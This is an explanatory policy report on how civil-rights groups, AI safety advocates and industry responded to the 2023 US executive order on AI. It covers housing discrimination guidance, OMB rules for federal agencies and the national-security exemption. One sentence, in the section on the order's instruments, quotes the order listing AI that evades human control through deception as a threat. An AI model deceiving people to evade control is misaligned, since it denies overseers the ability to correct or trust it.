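# How civil-rights groups, AI safety advocates and industry responded to the 2023 US executive order on AI

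## What the order required and how the responses were made

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. It directed federal agencies to guard against discrimination by automated systems, such as those that help decide who gets housing, benefits or a job. It also required companies developing the most powerful AI models to tell the government how they trained and tested them. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

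The order covered both civil rights and AI safety, so groups that rarely comment on the same text all responded to it. Civil-rights groups wanted protection against biased software. AI safety advocates, who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, wanted checks on the largest models. Large developers and trade associations wanted to protect their businesses, while a looser group of researchers, start-ups and investors defended open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Their verdicts differed because they wanted different things, but also because many of them responded on the day the order was announced, when they had read only a summary.

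### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Richards (2021), in the Congressional Research Service primer *Executive Orders*, notes that the Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them, though the power is widely accepted. An order has legal force only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated, and courts can review whether the president was entitled to act. An order cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated. Any later president can revoke it, and Glover records in *What You Need to Know About the Biden-Harris Executive Order on AI* that the 2023 order was revoked this way.

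These limits explain much of the order's design. Biden could not enact a national privacy law, so in the White House fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he called on Congress to pass one. To reach private companies, he had to rely on older statutes. The duty to report on large models rests on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, trace a planned rule on foreign customers of American cloud-computing firms to a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Biden also used federal funding, directing agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous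 sequences.

The order did not bind independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, because its definition of "agency" leaves them out. The president could encourage them to act but did not command them to.

In *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that the administration had relied on its executive powers because Congress had failed to agree on legislation. It said this left understaffed agencies to carry out the order's plans, and asked how anyone would enforce them.

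### Eight policy areas and four main instruments

The Federal Register, the government's official journal, printed the 36-page order on 1 November 2023 as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities, across eight policy areas.

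| Policy area | Section | One of the instructions under it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 4 | Make developers of the most powerful models report on training and safety tests |
| Innovation and competition | 5 | Start a pilot program giving researchers and students access to AI resources and data |
| Workers | 6 | Write principles for employers on job displacement, labor standards and data collection |
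| Bias and civil rights | 7 | Give landlords, benefits programs and federal contractors guidance on discriminatory algorithms |
| Consumer protection | 8 | Set up a program to receive reports of harm from AI in healthcare |
| Privacy | 9 | Review how agencies use personal data bought from brokers |
| Federal use of AI | 10 | Issue standards that protect rights and safety when agencies use AI |
| International leadership | 11 | Develop AI standards with other countries |

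The order's longest part is on safety and security, with 27 requirements by Harris and Jaikaran's count, compared with 21 for innovation and competition. These counts are a poor guide to the requirements' force, though, because many of the 27 direct an agency to study something, write a report or draft a guideline, and only a few bind a private company.

The order bound companies most directly through compulsory reports on what it calls dual-use foundation models. The Federal Register text defines such a model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data's own structure, without human labels), that has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The text gives three examples: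 helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model still meets the definition if its developer adds safeguards that block dangerous uses. In practice, developers had to report if the computing power used to train their model exceeded a threshold. The Department of Commerce had 90 days to impose the requirement.

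Guidance is much weaker. In it, the government explains to landlords, employers or prosecutors how it thinks existing law applies to a new tool, or describes good practice, without creating a new offense. Standards are similar. The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement and standards body, 270 days to write guidelines on building AI safely and on red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm. The stated aim was to promote "consensus industry standards", and companies could decline to follow them.

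The fourth instrument is rules for the government's own use of AI. A president's authority is strongest here because the agencies answer to him. The order required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management, to issue guidance that agencies would have to follow. OMB published the final version in March 2024. For civil-rights groups, these rules carried most of the order's binding force because the federal government buys and uses AI on a very large scale.

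### The Blueprint and the companies' promises

Two earlier documents supplied much of the material. One was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. Its five principles said that automated systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination, protect people's data, come with notice and an explanation, and leave people a human alternative. The Blueprint was not binding. *About this Document* stated that it "does not constitute U.S. government policy" and was not meant to limit any lawful activity by police, national-security or intelligence agencies.

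The other document, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published by the White House, contains promises made on 21 July 2023 by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned parameters that make up a model, and to develop ways, such as watermarks, to mark AI-generated content. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies that signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

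The order turned part of the companies' promise about testing into a legal duty by requiring developers of the largest models to give their red-team results to the government. Its statement of principles cites the Blueprint as one of several "important steps" on which the administration would build, but the order did not make the Blueprint's five principles law for federal agencies.

### What the groups had asked for

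Civil-rights groups had asked for them to be made law. On 3 August 2023 nine organizations wrote to Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris. One of them, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 national organizations, published the text as *Letter to the White House on Forthcoming AI Executive Order*. The others included the NAACP, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Center for American Progress. The nine wrote that "AI should work, and work for everyone," and that the government should not use a system until it had been shown to be effective, safe and nondiscriminatory.

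Their demands were specific:

- The Blueprint should bind every federal agency, contractor and grantee, with no exemption for law enforcement or national security.
- Agencies should submit plans within 90 days and carry them out within a year.
- Agencies and contractors should stop using any system that failed to comply.
- A White House body, such as a new council on AI, should coordinate the work.
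- Agencies should publish fuller and more readable lists of the AI they use, and collect less personal data.

The groups also argued against a compromise they expected, saying that neither OMB guidance alone nor compliance with NIST's existing framework for managing AI risk would make the Blueprint binding. More than 60 organizations repeated the point on 5 September in a letter on the letterhead of the Center for American Progress (2023), writing that they "would not consider it sufficient" merely to put the Blueprint into the OMB guidance. It is fair to judge their later praise against that statement, because the order left the government's own use of AI largely to OMB. The order did set up the council they wanted, with department heads and senior White House officials as members.

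On 3 August, the ACLU (2023) wrote to Harris asking for an order centered on equity, safety and non-discrimination. Four days later, Upturn's *Letter to the Biden-Harris Administration on their forthcoming AI Executive Order* (2023), from a group of civil-rights, technology and research organizations, called for anti-discrimination testing. On 11 October, Senator Edward J. Markey (2023), Representative Pramila Jayapal and 14 other lawmakers asked Biden to write the Blueprint into the order.

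AI safety advocates had made their best-known public demands earlier in the year, though not as requests for an executive order. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In May the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Almost anything in the order would look modest compared with a pause, but the order could also look like a breakthrough because it was a first official response to the danger.

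The large developers had already agreed to the voluntary commitments that the order built on, so little in it surprised them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, wanted a framework that scaled regulation to risk and relied on industry standards.

### The week of 30 October

The White House released the fact sheet on Monday morning. An Associated Press story, *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), first went online at 10:58 a.m., and Biden began speaking at about 2:50 p.m.

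At the signing in the East Room, Biden greeted cabinet members, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and other members of Congress, state and local officials, and leaders from technology, business, labor, academia and civil rights (Biden, 2023, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*). Boak and O'Brien reported that ReNika Moore, who directed the ACLU's racial justice program, attended. After signing, Biden thanked the businesses developing AI for being "incredibly responsible" and for "educating us on this".

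Miller (2023), in *AI Orders and Summits and Forums, Oh My!*, listed the order alongside two other AI events that week, the British government's AI Safety Summit and another of the Senate's closed-door "Insight Forums". Harris left for Britain on Tuesday, and the summit opened on Wednesday 1 November, the day the Federal Register printed the order. OMB published its draft guidance within days of the signing. This timing matters particularly for the civil-rights statements, because anyone who commented on Monday was praising or criticizing an instruction to write rules for federal agencies before the public had seen a draft of those rules.

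### Reading the statements

A reaction dated 30 October may rest on the fact sheet alone, which differs from the order in ways that affected some groups more than others. The White House promised in the fact sheet that the new measures would "ensure AI systems are safe, secure, and trustworthy before companies make them public". Biden went further in his speech and said he would make companies "prove" their most powerful systems safe before anyone could use them. The order's section on these systems, as Dougall and Ostrowski summarize it, requires companies to report. It gives no official the power to hold a model back. A reader who had only the fact sheet or the speech could easily have thought the order required a form of licensing, in which a company needs government permission before it trains or releases a model.

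The fact sheet also left out the computing threshold and the public consultation on open-weight models. Defenders of open release cared most about these two provisions, so they had little to react to until the full text came out.

The page of endorsements that the White House (2023) published on 31 October can also mislead. The White House said there that members of Congress, leading technology companies and civil society leaders had "applauded" the order. The page has 27 entries, one dated 1 November, so staff must have added to it after it first appeared. All six members of Congress on it are Democrats. Of the 15 companies that had signed the voluntary commitments, it quotes only Microsoft, Adobe and Google's parent company, Alphabet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are missing, as are the ACLU, the NAACP, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. Only two entries mention catastrophe.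 The president of a teachers' union referred to an "existential threat", and the head of the Federation of American Scientists said his organization did not think AI posed one.

A group's absence from the White House's list is weak evidence that it disapproved of the order, since it might have said nothing that day or said something the White House chose not to use. Some of the listed statements also don't express approval. Alphabet's chief legal officer said the company was still "reviewing" the order, and the entry for the Center for Democracy & Technology is a tweet that links to the fact sheet and says the order would come out later that day.

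The excerpts also omit reservations. The White House quoted one sentence from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in which the Chamber "appreciates the priorities outlined" in the order. The next sentence of the full statement, published as *AI EO Timeline* (2023), reads: "However, substantive and process problems still exist." The Chamber went on to object to short deadlines and warn regulators against overreach.

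The White House also quoted civil-rights groups selectively. It quoted Maya Wiley, president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, saying that her coalition was "gratified". It left out her warning that "we must not allow it to be the only step" and her call for comprehensive civil-rights legislation, both of which appear in the group's *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step* (2023). It kept the phrase "critical step" from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's statement but cut the passage on harmful uses of AI by police.

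The cutting left in some caveats, including Senator Richard Blumenthal's remark that Congress "must also act" and an acknowledgment by the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, that there was "much ground to cover". But the full statements are better evidence of how the Chamber, the Leadership Conference and the Lawyers' Committee responded. The Chamber's statement devotes more space to objections than to praise. The two civil-rights groups' statements are mainly favorable, with shorter passages on what still had to be done.

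## Rules against discrimination: what civil-rights groups welcomed

Most of what the civil-rights groups praised is in two sections of the order. Section 7 addresses discrimination in criminal justice, public benefits, housing and hiring, mostly through guidance. Section 10.1 relies mostly on binding rules and covers federal agencies' own use of AI.

### Who had to do what

Neither section put a new duty directly on a private company. The main instructions in the Federal Register text were these:

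| Section | Who had to act | What they had to do | Deadline | Whom it could bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | Head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division | Call a meeting of the heads of federal civil-rights offices | 90 days | Federal offices |
| 7.2 | Secretary of Health and Human Services | Publish a plan on automated systems that states and localities use to run benefits | 180 days | Nobody directly |
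| 7.2 | Secretary of Agriculture | Issue guidance to state and local benefits offices | 180 days | Nobody; advice |
| 7.3 | Secretary of Labor | Publish guidance for federal contractors on AI in hiring | 365 days | Nobody; advice on existing duties |
| 7.3 | Secretary of Housing and Urban Development | Issue guidance on tenant screening and online housing ads | 180 days | Nobody; advice on existing duties |
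| 7.3 | Directors of two financial regulators | Consider making firms check their lending models for bias | None | Lenders and others, if the directors chose to act |
| 10.1 | Director of OMB | Issue guidance on agencies' own use of AI | 150 days | Federal agencies |

The meeting under section 7.1 was about algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people of a particular race, sex or other protected group worse without justification. The officials were to discuss how to use their powers against it and how to work together. The attorney general also had to support agencies in enforcing existing civil-rights laws where AI was involved and to "consider" training state and local prosecutors, but the section did not require anyone to open a case.

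Section 7.2 directed agencies to use their civil-rights offices to prevent unlawful discrimination by AI in federal programs and benefits, though not in their civil or criminal enforcement work. Its instructions to the Department of Agriculture, which runs food assistance, are the most concrete in section 7. The department's guidance had to identify when states should report their use of an automated system and when applicants could appeal to a human reviewer. It also had to help states set up their systems so that someone could audit the logic behind an individual decision.

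Section 7.3 is less strict on lending than on rental housing because the regulators concerned are independent. The order only encouraged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to have firms examine their lending and appraisal models for bias. In Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?*, Aaron Klein found this surprisingly weak, given how much lenders rely on automated credit scores, and noted that the order omits the banking regulators. He feared that regulators would hold new AI systems to difficult standards while exempting the older FICO score, which critics already accused of perpetuating racial bias.

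Section 10.1 is stricter. OMB's guidance had to make each agency appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days and had to list uses of AI that agencies should presume to affect people's rights or safety. For such uses it had to set "required minimum risk-management practices". The order suggests what these should include:

- consulting the public and checking the quality of data
- assessing and reducing disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination
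- telling people that an agency is using AI
- monitoring the system once it is running
- giving people human consideration and a remedy when a decision goes against them.

According to the order, these practices derive from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's risk framework. Parts of the Blueprint could therefore become binding on agencies, but only through OMB guidance, a route the civil-rights groups had called insufficient that summer. The order also qualified the list with "where appropriate" and exempted national-security systems. For AI bought from vendors, the order called for OMB to make recommendations first and then, within 180 days of the guidance, to develop a way to bring contracts into line with it.

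### A rejected rental applicant

Suppose a Black woman applies for an apartment in early 2024. The landlord pays a screening company, whose software matches her details against credit files and court records. The software finds an eviction case she won, gives her a low score and recommends rejecting her, which the landlord does. She suspects that counting such cases shuts out Black applicants more often than white ones.

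Federal law gave her a possible claim before Biden signed the order. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans discrimination in renting on grounds including race, whether a person or a program makes the decision. It covers both intentional discrimination and "disparate impact", where a seemingly neutral policy unjustifiably harms a protected group. She could complain to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), or sue within two years. She might also have a claim against the screening company. In its guidance on tenant screening, HUD (2024) cited two federal court rulings, from 2019 and July 2023, that such companies can be liable in some circumstances. It also cited a later ruling in the first case, where the court found the plaintiff had not proved that the company had made housing unavailable.

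The order gave HUD 180 days to explain the law, but it added no new rights. It did not require the company to test its software for bias, or the landlord to tell her that a score had counted against her. HUD dated its guidance 29 April 2024, the first working day after the deadline, and announced it on 2 May together with guidance on housing ads (HUD, 2024). HUD said it was acting in accordance with the order, but also that the screening document fulfilled an earlier promise in the administration's Blueprint for a Renters Bill of Rights, so it might have published something similar without the order.

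The guidance was still useful to someone in her position. HUD wrote that landlords remain responsible for their rental decisions even if they have largely outsourced screening. A screening company can also be liable even though the landlord formally makes the choice, and providing a score or recommendation is often enough involvement. Disclaimers generally protect neither. A tenant's lawyer could quote all this in a letter, and a cautious landlord might stop counting cases that tenants had won. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, called the document a "desperately needed clarification" in *HUD Takes Aim at Discriminatory Practices by Tenant Screening Companies*.

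Her main difficulty would be proving discrimination, because she would need evidence of the software's effect on many applicants, and HUD noted that screening companies tend not to disclose how their software works. Nicol Turner Lee, who applauded the order's nondiscrimination provisions in the Brookings collection, asked how anyone would identify a civil-rights violation inside an opaque system, and what recourse the injured person would have. The order left both questions to existing law. Section 7.2 would have done more for her if she had applied for food assistance, since the Department of Agriculture had to address appeals to human reviewers and audits of individual decisions. Section 10.1 would have helped only if a federal agency had used the software.

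Trump's revocation of the order left the Fair Housing Act in place, but HUD changed how it enforced the Act. In a memo on 16 September 2025, it told staff to concentrate on cases with the strongest evidence of intentional discrimination, according to *HUD Announces Key Fair Housing Updates*, by Beverly and Howard for the National Apartment Association, a landlords' trade group that had lobbied for the change. The next day HUD withdrew its 2024 guidance on housing ads, as its *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) records. Neither that notice nor Williams's *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (2026), which lists 13 further documents, includes the tenant-screening guidance. But the September memo also rescinded any guidance that conflicted with the new priorities, so relying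 on what the tenant-screening guidance says about disparate impact would be risky.

HUD went further in January 2026, when it proposed to repeal its own disparate-impact regulations and leave the matter to the courts (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). That September, fourteen state attorneys general responded with guidance affirming that federal and state civil-rights protections remained enforceable. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group, applauded them in a statement that described the administration as still moving to eliminate the disparate-impact standard (NFHA, 2026).

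The rejected applicant can still go to court, as HUD said in its withdrawal notice. Beverly and Howard also reminded landlords that the changes did not affect private lawsuits or state and local enforcement. Her best protection in 2026 is therefore the law that existed before the order, but she has lost a federal department likely to take up a disparate-impact complaint for her.

### Which provisions the groups praised

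Some of the warmest statements were the least specific. Derrick Johnson, president of the NAACP, watched Biden sign the order. In its statement, the NAACP (2023) applauded the administration for "taking the proactive steps necessary to make equitable outcomes a reality" but named no provision. Johnson called the order "just the beginning" and wanted its safeguards to cover voting rights.

Lisa Rice, president of the National Fair Housing Alliance, was also at the White House and issued her statement immediately afterwards. The group called the order "a bold step" against bias in automated systems, and Rice credited the administration with calling on federal agencies to reduce AI's risks. But the statement (NFHA, 2023) did not mention the instruction to HUD on tenant screening in section 7.3, the provision closest to the group's work. This was probably because of timing, since the fact sheet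 had promised only "clear guidance to landlords". The statement is therefore weak evidence of what the alliance thought of section 7.3, though it is good evidence that the group welcomed the administration's attention to the problem.

A day later, NCLC (2023) called the order "a much needed first step" toward keeping AI from widening racial gaps in housing, lending and credit, and asked for regulation and legislation to follow.

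The Lawyers' Committee was more specific about the areas covered. It said that the order "sets needed guardrails" in housing, labor, healthcare, government benefits and more, but found its treatment of police use inadequate. "Guardrails" is a generous term for the provisions on private housing and hiring, which called only for guidance, and fits the rules for federal agencies better. The Lawyers' Committee also said, accurately, that the order put into practice "several key principles" of the Blueprint, which is more careful than saying that the order had adopted the Blueprint.

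The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights focused mainly on the government's own use of AI. Its president, Maya Wiley, pointed to the government's influence as a buyer of AI and called the order the next step "to animate" the Blueprint's principles "inside the federal government". Alondra Nelson, who had led the Blueprint's development and by then advised Wiley, said more work was needed to make it "the architecture for federal regulation". Wiley's statement that the White House had "already adopted" the Blueprint overstated its legal standing, but her view of what the order could achieve inside agencies was well founded, provided that OMB wrote strong rules. The coalition's position was softer than in August, when it had asked for the whole Blueprint to bind agencies and contractors.

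The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, made the argument about government buying in more detail. EPIC (2023), which said it was relying on the fact sheet, commended the instruction to agencies to combat algorithmic discrimination but looked ahead to OMB's guidance on procurement. It wrote that government agencies increasingly relied on private companies' systems to make decisions, and that federal grants paid for many of the systems used by police departments, schools and benefits offices. Strict purchasing rules could therefore raise standards among vendors without a new law on the private sector. This was partly a forecast, and it depended on the weakest part of the order, which at first required only recommendations from OMB on purchased AI.

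UnidosUS, the largest Latino civil-rights organization in the country, applauded the order's training, technical assistance and coordination on civil-rights violations involving AI, the main provisions of section 7.1. It also supported the review of agencies' use of commercial data and the attention to AI's effects on workers, noting that AI hiring tools had discriminated by ethnicity. It paired nearly every compliment with a demand for stronger measures. Where the order called for best practices, UnidosUS wanted specific legal bans on uses that violate rights. It also asked for independent audits of both public and private systems, with the public-sector results published.

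The ACLU objected strongly to the order's treatment of policing and national security, but praised its use of existing civil-rights law. Cody Venzke, a senior policy counsel at the ACLU, said that the order "invokes existing civil rights authority to address discriminatory AI throughout the government". This is a good description of section 7. Old statutes are hard to repeal and already apply to new software, but a president who relies on them cannot give anyone a new right to sue. The ACLU also counted it as an important stride that agencies had to protect civil rights in "any use of AI in governmental programs". That description was too broad, because section 7.2 excludes enforcement.

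The AFL-CIO and a teachers' union both appeared on the White House's page of endorsements. They had reason to welcome section 6, which gave the Labor Department 180 days to publish principles for employers and let it consult unions in writing them.

### "All talk" and other objections

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, read the whole order and approved of it overall, mainly for its reports on large models. He was unimpressed by the civil-rights items, writing in *On the Executive Order*, "Once again, all talk, although that is the first step." He described the order as mostly a demand for reports from within the government, followed by more reports and many meetings.

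He was largely right about section 7, where the instructions amount to a meeting, a plan, several pieces of guidance and some encouragement. In the Brookings collection, Mark MacCarthy similarly complained that outside national security the order offered companies mostly voluntary standards, "as if these optional measures are all that is needed". Fight for the Future (2023), a digital-rights group, welcomed Biden's acknowledgement of the harms but found it hard to call the document much progress on its own, because he had left the real work to the agencies.

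The criticism fits section 10.1 less well. Mowshowitz summarized that section as committees, reports and new officials, and covered the safeguards with a remark about "all the usual boogeyman threats". He did not mention the "required minimum risk-management practices". Those practices would bind agencies, so they could change what agencies did if OMB wrote them well.

Another objection concerned the timing of checks for bias. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, agreed with the order's values but told CNBC that it relied too heavily on red-teaming, in which testers look for faults once the model exists (*Biden’s AI order didn’t go far enough to address fairness*, 2023). She said this "works a bit like whack-a-mole". She wanted methods that developers use earlier, such as disaggregated evaluation, which measures performance separately for different groups.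 This lets developers watch for gaps as they add training data.

Sections 7 and 10.1 support her point. Landlords, benefits offices and federal agencies usually get a model after someone else has built it, so instructions to them come late. The healthcare section contains one exception. It gave a task force at the Department of Health and Human Services a year to write a strategic plan that covered, among much else, using representative data "when developing new models". But the plan covered only one sector. Biden would have needed a law that let him regulate how developers in general train models for fairness, and the order cites none.

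CNBC reported that Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, thought the order fell short on redress, or penalties when AI systems harm marginalized people. Section 10.1 mentions remedies only for decisions by federal agencies, which leaves out the rejected renter, and it sets no penalties.

Charlton McIlwain, a professor at New York University, wrote in New America's *Public Interest Technologists React to Executive Order on AI* (2023) that the order's "investigative and prosecutorial mandates give it some teeth". The order's text hardly supports this, since section 7.1 calls for coordination, training and support for enforcement, and sets no target for investigations. His criticism is more persuasive. He called the order "long on advancing civil rights" but "short on advancing equity", because it doesn't define equity and in practice treats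 it as reducing harm. He thought equity also meant giving the people most harmed by discrimination the power to design new systems.

Conservatives objected to the same word for the opposite reason. Christopher Rufo of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, said that the order would require AI companies to "ensure that AI advances equity", and saw it as an attempt to build diversity programs into every AI system. Gene Hamilton of America First Legal warned of race-based benefits and prosecutions in which "no human actually makes the decisions". The Washington Examiner's *What Biden’s artificial intelligence executive order does on equity and diversity* quotes both men. Neither reading matches sections 7 and 10.1 of the order, which put no such duty on AI companies and call for human review of decisions about benefits. But Rufo was right that the order made equity an aim of federal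 AI policy, and the next administration set out to remove that aim.

### What OMB delivered

OMB issued its guidance, memorandum M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, the order's 150-day deadline. The memorandum gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply the minimum practices to AI that affected rights or safety, or else stop using it. The nine organizations had asked for such a cutoff in their August 2023 letter. However, an agency could ask OMB for more time, and its chief AI officer could waive a requirement for a particular system.

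The practices were more detailed than the order. Before using a system, an agency had to assess its likely impact and test it in realistic conditions. If the system affected people's rights, the agency also had to look for unequal effects on different groups and reduce any discrimination it found. It had to consult affected communities, notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, and offer human review. Where practicable, people could opt out in favor of a human. The list of uses presumed to affect rights included tenant screening, but the memorandum applied only to federal agencies, so it did not cover software used by private landlords.

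The Leadership Conference kept its approval conditional. In *Anniversary of AI Executive Order Renews Call for Action*, published on the order's first anniversary, Bagchi repeated the White House's count of more than 100 completed actions and wrote that the coalition would check whether the agencies' efforts were "sufficiently robust". The agencies still had a month until their deadline under the OMB memorandum.

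M-24-10 outlasted the order by about ten weeks. On 3 April 2025 OMB replaced it with memorandum M-25-21, which kept much of its structure. Agencies still had to have chief AI officers and publish lists of their AI uses. They also had to test important systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, and give people a way to appeal. The new memorandum merged the rights and safety categories into "high-impact AI" and gave agencies a year to comply. It kept the rule that agencies must stop using systems that did not meet the requirements, and the power to waive those requirements. OMB removed the separate duties to assess effects on equity and reduce algorithmic discrimination, the duty to notify people of adverse decisions, and the option to choose a human instead.

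## Police, immigration and national security: what civil-liberties groups found missing

The order mostly put off decisions about the use of AI by police, border and intelligence agencies. Section 7.1 called for a study of AI in criminal justice, and section 4.8 left AI in national-security systems to a future memorandum. The ACLU and the Lawyers' Committee objected, though both had praised the order's rules against discrimination. Their case was strong on national security. They were also right that the order set few limits on police use of AI, but a president has limited power over policing because most American police officers work for states and cities.

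### A study of AI in criminal justice

Section 7.1 of the order gave the attorney general a year to send the president a report on the use of AI in areas including sentencing, parole, bail, police surveillance, forensic analysis and predictive policing, in which software uses past crime data to forecast where crime will happen. The report had to identify where AI could make police more efficient and accurate. It also had to recommend best practices, including "safeguards and appropriate use limits", so the order envisaged limits on police only as recommendations.

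The list does not name facial recognition, though police surveillance would include it. The section also refers to Biden's 2022 order on policing, which had already set up an interagency study of the technology.

The section gave the attorney general a year to review work already done under part of the 2022 policing order and, "if appropriate", reassess the government's capacity to investigate officers who violate people's rights by using AI. This was the closest the section came to helping people whom police had wronged. The instruction could have led to better training for federal prosecutors, but it set no rules for police forces.

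### The national-security exemption

Section 10.1 exempted AI from the OMB guidance "when it is used as a component of a national security system". Section 4.8 gave two White House advisers 270 days to oversee the drafting of a separate memorandum and submit it to the president. The memorandum was to require risk-management practices for uses of AI that might affect the rights or safety of "United States persons" and, "in appropriate contexts", of other people.

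For the meaning of "national security system", the order points to a federal information-security statute, 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6). A system run by an agency or its contractor qualifies if its use involves any of the following:

- intelligence activities
- code-making and code-breaking related to national security
- command and control of military forces
- equipment that is an integral part of a weapon
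- work critical to the direct fulfillment of a military or intelligence mission, other than routine administration such as payroll.

A system also qualifies if procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

This definition depends mainly on what a system does rather than which agency owns it. It is easy to apply to a missile's guidance software but harder at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose staff inspect luggage and process visa and asylum cases but also gather intelligence. *Statement of Patrick Toomey* (2023), written for a Senate forum on behalf of the ACLU, describes the department's Automated Targeting System, which applies secret rules to biographical and other data to judge whether a traveler is a threat. The system's results can lead to long detentions at the border, intrusive searches or unexplained visa denials. Other DHS programs use it to vet people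 applying for immigration benefits.

If the system flagged an American returning from a family visit abroad, the traveler would have no way of knowing whether its use counted as ordinary border screening or as part of an intelligence activity. OMB's guidance would apply to ordinary screening, so the department would have to test the system and look for unequal effects on different groups. The guidance would not apply to intelligence activities, and no replacement guidance existed yet.

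Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, wrote in Just Security's *Experts React* (2023) that an official had cited the statute at a briefing before the order's release, but that it still was not clear "what exactly is being carved out". The order's wording added to the confusion, because section 10.1 exempts only national-security systems, while section 4.8 says the memorandum should also cover AI used "for military and intelligence purposes", which could be a wider category.

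The ACLU's statement was more definite, saying that the order exempted systems that "routinely impact Americans in the context of surveillance, immigration, and border activities". This goes a little further than the order's text, which does not exempt immigration or border agencies as such. As Toomey noted, OMB's draft guidance listed immigration decisions and risk assessments of people entering the country among the uses that needed safeguards. OMB therefore evidently expected to cover some of these systems, though nobody outside the government could tell how many.

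### What the groups objected to

ReNika Moore of the ACLU said that the administration "essentially kicks the can down the road" on national security and law enforcement, where AI was already widespread and could affect people's liberty. The order did postpone decisions on national security, and section 7.1 mostly did the same for law enforcement. But Moore's criticism did not account for the OMB guidance under section 10.1, which applied to federal police except when they used national-security systems. OMB's draft listed facial matching as a use that affects people's rights.

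When OMB issued the final version in March 2024, the ACLU called its scope "appropriately broad" but said that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement diluted it. This describes the problem better than the claim that federal police were subject only to a study.

Cody Venzke, also of the ACLU, made the more basic objection that the order did not address whether AI should be used "in any particular context or use case at all". The minimum practices in section 10.1 mostly concern how to manage a system, and an agency that follows them may generally use the system. The order even discouraged agencies from broadly banning generative AI, which produces text or images, though it told them to limit access to specific services where the risks justified it.

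Fight for the Future wanted no AI decision-making in hiring and firing, military actions, the identification of suspects, pretrial release and detention, sentencing, probation or parole. Section 7.1 of the order lists most of these criminal-justice uses as subjects for best practices. Caitlin Seeley George, the group's campaigns director, objected that there was "no 'best' way" to automate decisions with such serious consequences. She called the order's treatment of police a "gaping hole" and said that reports were "miles away" from directives that would hold anyone accountable.

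The Lawyers' Committee took a narrower position in its statement, which did not ask for a ban. It acknowledged that the order told agencies to assess AI in criminal justice, but said this was not enough to address harmful uses such as "the discriminatory use of facial recognition technologies". Its president, Damon Hewitt, wanted civil-rights protections to extend to police use of AI and said he looked forward to working with the administration on this.

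Patel accepted that national security work might need adjustments to the order's procedures, but argued that its principles mattered at least as much there, since the public would also want intelligence programs to be safe, effective and non-discriminatory. She said the order could have stated that these principles applied immediately, even if the details came later. Bishop Garrison of George Mason University's National Security Institute said the White House should have published the security guidance alongside the civilian guidance, or even before it, and redacted only the most sensitive parts.

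Toomey criticized what he called a "two-tiered approach" and asked senators to press Biden to extend OMB's draft safeguards to national-security agencies. Exceptions would be public and limited to particular uses for which an agency could show a security need. This would have put the burden of proof on agencies, whereas the order exempted a whole category of systems without first requiring a justification.

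### Why the administration wanted a separate track

The administration explained its reasoning more fully a year later, in the memorandum (White House, 2024). It cited the "diverse authorities and missions" of the agencies concerned, the speed of technological change, the need to protect classified information, and the president's authority over military operations as commander in chief.

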